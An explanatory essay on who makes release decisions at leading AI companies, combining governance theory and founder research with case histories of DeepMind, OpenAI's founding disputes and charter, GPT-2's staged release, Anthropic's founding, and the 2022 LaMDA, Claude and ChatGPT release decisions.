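# Who decides at fast-growing AI companies, and how founders' beliefs affect safety

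## Who makes decisions at an AI company

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems in the Western world. When one of them has trained a new model, the software behind a product such as a chatbot, people at the company decide whether to release it, delay it, limit who may use it, or withhold it. Few laws governed that choice before the mid-2020s, and most of the people it affects have no say in it. In a 2023 description of its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for the harm they suffer.

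In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the board of directors and can remove or sue its members. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. At an AI company, the staff train the model, test it and write up the results. Several AI companies have added an internal safety body, which may be a committee of directors, a panel of executives or a team of researchers. It reviews test results under the company's safety policy, which is its published rules on how to test models for severe risks and what the company must do in response to the results. Some of these bodies can block a release, while others can only advise. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board-level safety committee.

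Few product releases go through every level of decision-making at a company. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter, but rarely on a product, and the board may hear of a launch only after the executives have decided on it. A company's leadership group is the handful of founders and executives who make its major decisions.

Investors in start-ups want more than a vote, so venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra privileges, and insist on seats on the board. Fan and Nguyen describe how these seats let the firms influence the budget, the hiring and firing of senior managers and the sale of the company. A venture firm can also end up owning far more of the company than its founder does. At the start-up NetScaler, one firm eventually held 60% and the founder 3%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all departed from this arrangement in different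 ways.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to decide, through votes, board seats or a written policy. Effective control is the ability to get a decision carried out, whatever the documents say. The economists Aghion and Tirole made almost the same distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They proposed that differences in what people know explain why one person can have formal control while another has effective control.

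Take a board that may always overrule its chief executive. Both sides spend effort on finding out which project is best. With probability E the board learns enough to judge for itself, and it then picks the project it likes most. Otherwise it depends on the chief executive, who is well informed with probability e and proposes a personal favourite. The board accepts, because to choose blindly would be worse. If neither side knows enough, nothing happens. The board's expected payoff is

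E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (the board's cost of learning),

where B is the value to the board of its own favourite project, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that value it can expect when the chief executive's favourite goes ahead instead. Suppose that the board is well informed one time in ten and the chief executive nine times in ten. The board's own choice then prevails in 10% of cases and the chief executive's in 81%, although the board holds the legal right in all of them. How much this matters depends on α. If the two sides want nearly the same thing, the board loses little.

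Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Two of them, overload and urgency, are easy to imagine at a company that is growing fast and racing its rivals. They also give the example of an outside thesis examiner who gets involved only once the thesis is finished and then usually has to accept it. A safety body that first sees a model in the week of its launch is in much the same position.

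A board can lose effective control through staff opposition as well as through ignorance. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### Public benefit corporations and special voting shares

One of the two main legal tools for founders who want safety to count in a company's top-level decisions is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter. Directors of a conventional company in Delaware, the state where most large American companies have their legal home, may consider other people's interests only so far as this also serves the shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The Delaware Code's *Public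 Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

The duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to members of the public as such. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. An informed director with no conflict of interest meets the duty unless the decision is "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

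A Delaware court applied these rules for the first time on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. A company had agreed to a financing that could raise two investors' holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation need not simply seek the best price when they sell control. By the same reasoning, the law would probably protect a board whether it withheld a profitable model or released it, provided that the directors had informed themselves and had a rational purpose, so public benefit status allows caution but does not guarantee it. The status has also been easier to give up since 2020, when, according to Cooley, Delaware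 stopped requiring a supermajority of shareholders to approve adopting or dropping it.

A special voting share changes who sits on the board. It carries far more votes than its economic value would normally bring, or carries votes with no economic value at all. In a company with 1,000 shares of equal value, for example, investors might own 850 shares with one vote each, and the founder 150 shares with ten votes each. The founder would then have 1,500 of the 2,350 votes, or 64%, while owning 15% of the company's value, and could elect every director.

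If the company also issues one share that pays nothing but lets a foundation name three of the five directors, the founder's 64% fills only the other two seats. The foundation's three directors can then outvote the founder's two to delay a model. But if those three learn of the model only when it is announced, the founder still effectively controls its release. Anthropic's Class T stock, held by a trust with no financial stake, is a real example of such a share.

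### Two claims that need separate evidence

Fast growth may weaken a company's board while also spreading decisions among dozens of teams. The theory of overload lends some support to the common claim that fast growth leaves major decisions to small groups, since a board that meets a few times a year will know less and less about a company that doubles in size between meetings. But executives get overloaded too. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of Du Pont, General Motors and Standard Oil, whose managers moved to a more decentralised structure after the companies had greatly expanded. To learn whether a small group makes the major decisions, one has to find out who decided particular cases, since growth in headcount is consistent with either outcome.

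The other claim, that founders' beliefs change safety outcomes, can be false even where power is highly concentrated. Five people may decide everything at a company but face so much competition that any other five would have released the same model in the same month. Founders' beliefs can also matter where power is widely spread. A founder who worries about dangerous models may hire people who share that worry and write it into the safety policy. After the founder steps back, hundreds of employees may still act on it.

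### What research on founders has found

That last possibility is a case of founder imprinting, the lasting effect of founders' early choices on how an organisation works after it has grown. The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that the history of a type of organisation determines some aspects of its present structure. His argument is reprinted as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010). Stinchcombe was writing about whole classes of organisation, and later researchers applied the idea to single firms and their founders.

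Other researchers studied a company's current leaders. In *Upper Echelons* (1984), Hambrick and Mason proposed that top managers' backgrounds "partially" predict a company's strategic choices and performance, but the paper did not test its propositions. Hambrick later restated the mechanism in *Upper Echelons Theory* (2007), arguing that executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they interpret a situation and therefore what they choose.

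The most detailed evidence on founders comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) describes how the researchers identified 676 firms that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees, approached 250 and signed up the first 100 in 1994. Later rounds enlarged the sample. Interviewers asked each founder about having "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. The team sorted the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the firm, whom the founder wanted to hire and how the founder planned to coordinate the work. Five combinations stood out. The shares below come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) and cover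 156 firms.

| Founder's model | What keeps employees | Basis for hiring | Means of control | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Present skills | Peers and culture | 31% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 8% |
| Commitment | Emotional bonds | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Present skills | Formal procedures | 5% |
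| Autocracy | Money | Present skills | Direct oversight | 3% |

The remaining 45% of founders fitted none of the five.

In 49% of the firms, the current chief executive's employment model differed from the founder's. Hannan and colleagues tracked failures up to June 2001. The hazard of failure, which is the rate at which firms still in business go under, was about 3.3 times as high in firms that had changed their model as in firms that had kept it (e^1.18, from an estimate of 1.18 on a logarithmic scale). Bringing in a chief executive from outside without changing the model made no appreciable difference. None of the firms founded on the commitment model failed, but the sample included only 11 of them. Among the 42 firms that later went public, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly in those that had changed their model.

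One reason may be that people leave. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) analyzed staff figures from 101 firms and found higher turnover at those that had changed their organizational model, apparently concentrated among the longest-serving employees. Higher turnover was associated with weaker revenue growth.

These results deserve some caution even for the firms studied. The failure estimate is based on 28 failures among 154 firms. Founders described their original intentions years later, and the sample excluded firms that had failed early. Baron and colleagues could not tell exactly when a firm had changed its model, so heavy turnover might have prompted the change rather than resulted from it. They called their findings "suggestive, not definitive". The 2006 study reduces the timing problem by relating changes to later events, but some unmeasured factor could have caused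 both. Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that some firms tightened control under pressure from investors when money was short, and a shortage of money can itself cause a firm to fail. The researchers did adjust for revenue and venture funding, and the turnover result held when they accounted for layoffs and financial turmoil.

The sizes of these effects surely do not carry over to AI companies, since they describe small firms in one region in the 1990s, and Baron and colleagues did not claim that their five models apply anywhere else. The mechanism is more likely to carry over. In some of these firms, the founder's assumptions outlasted a change of chief executive, and abandoning them seems to have driven out longer-serving employees. If AI companies behave the same way, a wave of departures among early safety staff would be one sign that the leadership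 had moved away from its founding premises. Growth adds to the strain. Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a firm gets larger, but that switching to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous.

The gap in subject matter is wider, because the Stanford team studied beliefs about employment and measured survival, staff turnover and market value. They did not examine whether a founder's ethical views made a product safer. Such views may have less effect, because a founder applies an idea about hiring with every new employee, whereas a belief about catastrophic risk may affect a few decisions a year, each with a great deal of money at stake. About half of these firms had dropped the founder's model of employment within roughly their first decade, so an early commitment to safety may not last either.

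The closest large body of evidence on harmful conduct is about corporate responsibility in general. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, by Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, pooled 420 studies. Most of the CEO traits it examined were correlated with responsible conduct by the company, but their correlation with irresponsible conduct was less consistent. The second result is more relevant here because safety at an AI company is largely a matter of avoiding harm.

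### A test for particular cases

With so little direct research, the claim about founders' beliefs has to stand or fall on individual decisions. A decision counts as good evidence for it if four conditions hold:

1. The person stated the belief before the decision, in a form that one can date. Explanations given afterwards are too easy to fit to the result.
2. The person had the authority to decide at the time, through formal or effective control.
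3. The decision fits the belief, and someone without the belief might well have decided otherwise.
4. Rival explanations such as competition, money or law do not account for the decision equally well.

Suppose a founder writes in January that nobody should release a model able to help design a pathogen, holds a majority of votes in June, and delays such a model in July. The delay is weak evidence of the founder's convictions if the company also lacked the computers to serve the model to customers that summer. It is much stronger evidence if the computers were ready and a rival was about to launch.

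Under this test, a quick launch can be as good evidence as a delay that a founder's beliefs influenced a decision, because some founders sincerely think that early and wide release is safer. The test can rarely provide certainty, since nobody can rerun the decision with a different founder. The closest substitute is to compare two companies that faced the same market and the same laws at the same time, but whose leaders had expressed different views beforehand.

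## 2010 to 2020: founders who feared that one person would control AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or outdoes people at most intellectual work. According to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis told a newspaper that AGI would master fields such as cancer, climate change and finance. Anyone who believes this has good reason to worry about who will own AGI. Over the next ten years, this worry led founders to start new laboratories, usually because they distrusted whoever ran an existing one.

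### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

According to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis wanted to gather the best AI developers into one team, an idea that people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A single team has no rival to race, so it can slow down when its work becomes dangerous. But the outcome then depends on who controls the team.

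In January 2014 Google agreed to buy DeepMind, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology and that Google had agreed to create one. The two companies then declined to name its members. The founders had given up their voting shares in return for a board whose members and powers outsiders could not check.

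DeepMind also held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who both later backed OpenAI. In a passage that the *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them "to double-cross him". Musk had his own reasons to distrust Google. Its co-founder Larry Page thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk reacted strongly against this view.

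DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, arguing that their research was sensitive. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they suggested a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Instead, the managers got an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives.

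DeepMind's founders probably had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when Facebook was also interested. Afterwards they had some effective control over the research because they knew far more about it than Google's managers did, but Google owned and funded the company. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated in 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 had been about $250 million, not counting computers. A laboratory that spends this much without a large income of its own can hardly leave its owner.

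### OpenAI's first plans for who would decide

Much of what is known about OpenAI's early years comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines emails from the court documents with emails that OpenAI published to defend itself. Each side chose emails that suited it, so the collection is selective. But the emails are dated, so they show what the founders told each other before they made their decisions.

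In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed the first plan for keeping AI out of one company's hands. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the proper use was unclear: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed "on all".

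By November 2015 the plan was a nonprofit whose board would start with Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. The three would then elect two outsiders. Altman also wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk did not comment on the rule, but he objected to the structure and thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

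OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Trial exhibits reported by The Verge indicate that Musk largely drafted its mission. In his draft, he promised that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". He also insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not. But the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI figures in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

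The founders were more cautious about sharing their research in private than in public. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that openly publishing AI could increase the danger. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer, and that "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science, to which Musk replied "Yup".

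### The dispute of 2017

Two years later OpenAI needed far more money than its donors had given. While training a program to play the video game Dota 2, its researchers found that progress depended mainly on running larger experiments. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 55 employees, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 and estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed that the next step should be a for-profit company and began negotiating over who would control it.

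Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying". According to Brockman, Musk was asking for 50% to 60% of the shares in September. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) adds that he demanded to be chief executive.

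On 13 September 2017, Musk proposed a board with four seats for an investment round that he would dominate and three for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His four seats would be a majority on a board of seven, a third of a board of twelve and a quarter of a board of sixteen. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk could have used his four seats to block every candidate and keep his majority indefinitely.

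A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that they no longer trusted his stated intention to give it up. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, but thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiation.

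Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit.

This episode is good evidence that a belief influenced a decision. Sutskever and Brockman had stated their belief in August, they could refuse because the project needed them, and many founders would have accepted a rich partner's terms. If anything, money had pulled them the other way, since they admitted in the same email that hopes of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control. The rivalry over the top job complicates this account, because Altman wanted it too, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the dispute as a power struggle that led to his becoming chief executive. The belief changed who would run OpenAI, but the emails give no sign that it made OpenAI's models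 any safer.

Brockman's private journal from November 2017 shows mixed motives. He wrote "the true answer is that we want him out", and also that converting to a for-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted the journal as proof that his co-founders had hidden their plans from him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and argued that Brockman was considering whether to promise Musk a commitment to the nonprofit, which he and Sutskever never gave. The longer extracts make the entries look less like a plot, but they also contain Brockman's prediction that Musk would say, correctly, that the co-founders had not been honest with him "about still wanting to do the for profit just without him".

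Musk next tried to bring OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he endorsed Karpathy's suggestion that Tesla's income could pay for the research. The others did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018, saying that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

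In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of principles. Altman had sent Musk a draft for comment a week earlier. The draft defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". It states that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity and commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In its most unusual promise, OpenAI says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

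The promise would be hard to keep, and the OpenAI leaders who would have to give up the race would also decide whether it applied. They would judge whether a rival shared their values, how careful it was and how close it was to building AGI, and they would negotiate the terms case by case. No outsider has the right to enforce the promise. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to race, because it commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

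OpenAI still had to raise the money. Its leaders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens, but dropped the idea after members of the safety team voiced concerns and Musk refused to support it. By March 2018 Altman was working on an investment with a capped return, at that point fifty times the sum invested. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. It limited the first investors' returns to one hundred times their investment and expected to set lower limits for later investors.

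Suppose one of those first investors put in $10 million, so that the cap was $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the cap would make no difference. If it came to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. Under the earlier figure of fifty times, the investor would have kept only $500 million. Very few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in history, which was the outcome its founders had in mind.

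The nonprofit's board controlled the company independently of the profit cap, and investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. On paper, this was the strongest control that any large AI laboratory had given to people without shares. The announcement listed eight directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were staff, and the other five were outsiders, including Hoffman, who was also one of the first investors.

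Altman had sent Musk the draft announcement and mentioned talks about an investment of several billion dollars. Musk asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Five years later Musk sued over this change of structure, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He had given $38 million in the early years and argued that the two men had turned to making money behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Snappr's *Musk v. Altman* reports that he wanted both men removed, the restructuring that had by then replaced the capped-profit company reversed, and up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that no ordinary nonprofit could have paid for the research and that Musk had once supported commercial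 structures himself, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and included testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, about events in 2023. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that both claims came after the three-year legal limit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

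The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise, or whether Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest partner, had helped them do so. Nor did it decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. The verdict shows that a founding donor who waits several years to sue can expect little help from the courts in preserving a nonprofit's original purpose, even if he has a fortune to spend on lawyers.

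### GPT-2, a release decision argued on safety grounds

In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could continue almost any passage in fluent English. Laboratories at the time commonly published such models in full, but OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. This was the first prominent case of an AI laboratory arguing for a limited release on safety grounds.

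OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months. Size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them usually write more convincingly.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages, OpenAI gave larger versions to selected research groups, looked for signs of misuse and worked on software to detect machine-written text.

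Many researchers objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing its model. Some thought that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and that outsiders could not check its claims without the model. Others pointed out that anyone with enough computing power could repeat the work. In August 2019, roughly six months after the delay began, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own model of 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

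When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model added little risk. Other partners found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on detection alone. It concluded that staged release was useful and hoped that other laboratories would develop their own norms. The absence of observed misuse only weakly supports that conclusion, because it is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous.

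The decision fits beliefs that OpenAI's founders had already put in writing. Sutskever had done so in his email of January 2016, and Brockman had prepared a statement for Wired that year saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI had also predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. Commercial secrecy explains the delay less well, since OpenAI gave the full model away within the year. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because OpenAI was about to present a new company to investors. OpenAI also lost little by being cautious, because GPT-2 was not a product and no customers were waiting for it.

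### The departure of Anthropic's founders

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer paying customers access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, while keeping the model on its own computers. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, who had co-written the GPT-2 paper, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues. They included Jack Clark, who had explained GPT-2's staged release to the press as the company's policy director. In 2021 seven former employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic.

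Those involved have given different reasons for the departure. OpenAI's friendly announcement in December 2020 said that the group planned a project with less product development and more research. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a harsher account from former employees. Several said that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with so powerful a technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei had played a part. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or commercialisation as such. He said that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, and that the disagreement was over how to do such things and whether to trust the people in charge. He thought it was more productive to pursue one's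 own vision than to argue with someone else's.

These accounts overlap more than they conflict. A dispute about safety easily becomes one about trust when one side has to rely on the other's promises, and people who have stopped trusting each other tend to quarrel. But most of these accounts were given years later, when Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and staff and had good reason to present the split as a matter of principle. The complaint about trust has some earlier support. Sutskever and Brockman made a similar complaint to Altman in September 2017, but they stayed at OpenAI and Altman remained in charge.

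## 2021 to early 2023: Anthropic holds back a chatbot and OpenAI releases one

About eighteen months after its founders had left OpenAI over trust and safety, Anthropic had to decide whether to release a chatbot, a language model adapted for conversation. In 2022 Anthropic had Claude, Google had LaMDA and OpenAI had ChatGPT, which were similar, but only OpenAI opened its chatbot to everyone that year. Because the three companies worked under the same laws at the same time, their decisions allow a rough comparison of leaders with different beliefs.

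### Google refuses to release LaMDA

Google's chatbot was the oldest. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began it around 2018 as a side project called Meena. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the type of model behind all three chatbots, later joined him, and the team renamed the program LaMDA. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business, describes how the two men pressed Google to release it. They wanted to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later put a demonstration online. Executives let the Assistant team experiment with LaMDA but kept refusing to let the public talk to it.

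They cited safety at the time. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, recalled that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release like GPT-2's, because the program fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had announced those principles in 2018. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years.

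Current and former employees said executives also had a commercial motive, because they feared that a public embarrassment would hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising. Search advertising supplied most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2022. Some employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler.

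Pichai was personally involved, but it is unclear how many other executives took part. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, he asked them to stay but would not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character Technologies. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. He said it dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside Google.

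### Anthropic keeps Claude for research

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, and the team that built it was in awe of it. That summer, the company continued internal safety testing instead of releasing it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME magazine, attributes this decision to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but Amodei says "we" when he talks about it. The company had about fifty people and seven co-founders, so he probably did not make the decision alone.

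The published explanations for holding Claude back all date from after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared on 8 March 2023, the month Claude became publicly available. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research ahead of public deployment and was now deploying Claude because the gap to "the public state of the art" had narrowed. It also warned that rapid progress could trigger races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems, but did not explicitly give this as its reason for holding Claude back. Later in 2023, New York Times reporter Kevin Roose visited the company and reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees had feared misuse.

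Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In February 2026 he said on a podcast reported by NDTV that an early release might have started an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely. These reasons are compatible, but the emphasis moved from research to misuse and then to the race, which was already under way when it became the main theme.

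### OpenAI launches ChatGPT

OpenAI's executives debated ChatGPT at length, though largely over whether it was worth the trouble. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that they spent an entire meeting on the question a few weeks before the launch, and that people were "not 100% sure that this was going to be the right thing" (interview summarised by OODA Loop). OpenAI was short of the chips that run its models, and it saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison (2025), a note on how close OpenAI came to not releasing ChatGPT).

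On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put ChatGPT online with a blog post and a few posts by Altman. The team called it a "low-key research preview" and knew about its flaws. It made things up, and it "couldn't even do arithmetic," as Liam Fedus, a senior OpenAI researcher, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Many employees did not notice the launch, including some in safety roles, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Those safety staff could not have had a say in approving it. Some employees who did know about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users within five days.

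OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal control over the company, but management did not tell the board's outside directors before launching ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She repeated this under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different account of the same testimony, in which Toner first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

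Shivon Zilis, who was on the board by then, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said that "the entire board" had raised the matter, which cannot be literally true, because Altman and Brockman were directors. Neither Toner nor Zilis was neutral. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis has four children with Musk, who brought the lawsuit. But their accounts agree, and Toner gave hers two years before the trial.

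Altman proposed in 2015 that the board approve any dangerous release. That rule would hardly have helped here, because executives who expected a minor research preview would not have thought it applied. If a board relies on management to identify important releases, it will miss the ones management underestimates.

### How far founders' beliefs explain the three decisions

The four-part test for particular cases gives a different result for each company.

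| Condition | Anthropic withholds Claude | Google withholds LaMDA | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stated beforehand | In part | Yes, but as company policy | In part |
| Authority to decide | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| Fits the belief, and others might have decided otherwise | Yes | Yes | Yes for Altman's wish to try things, no for the founders' fear of a race |
| Rival explanations fall short | Mostly | No | Unclear |

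Amodei's caution about releases goes back at least to GPT-2. What he thought about Claude in the summer of 2022 rests on later recollection.

The other explanations for Anthropic's delay are partly plausible. A start-up of fifty people would have struggled to serve a million users, and Nolan points out that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. But OpenAI was also short of chips, and its launch took little more than a web page, although it had Microsoft's support and two years' experience of selling access to its models. Anthropic could still have offered Claude to a few hundred customers. It had no established brand to protect, and competition should have pushed it to release Claude, which Perrigo writes could have brought it "fame and fortune". Funding probably made waiting easier, as the cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing that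 November.

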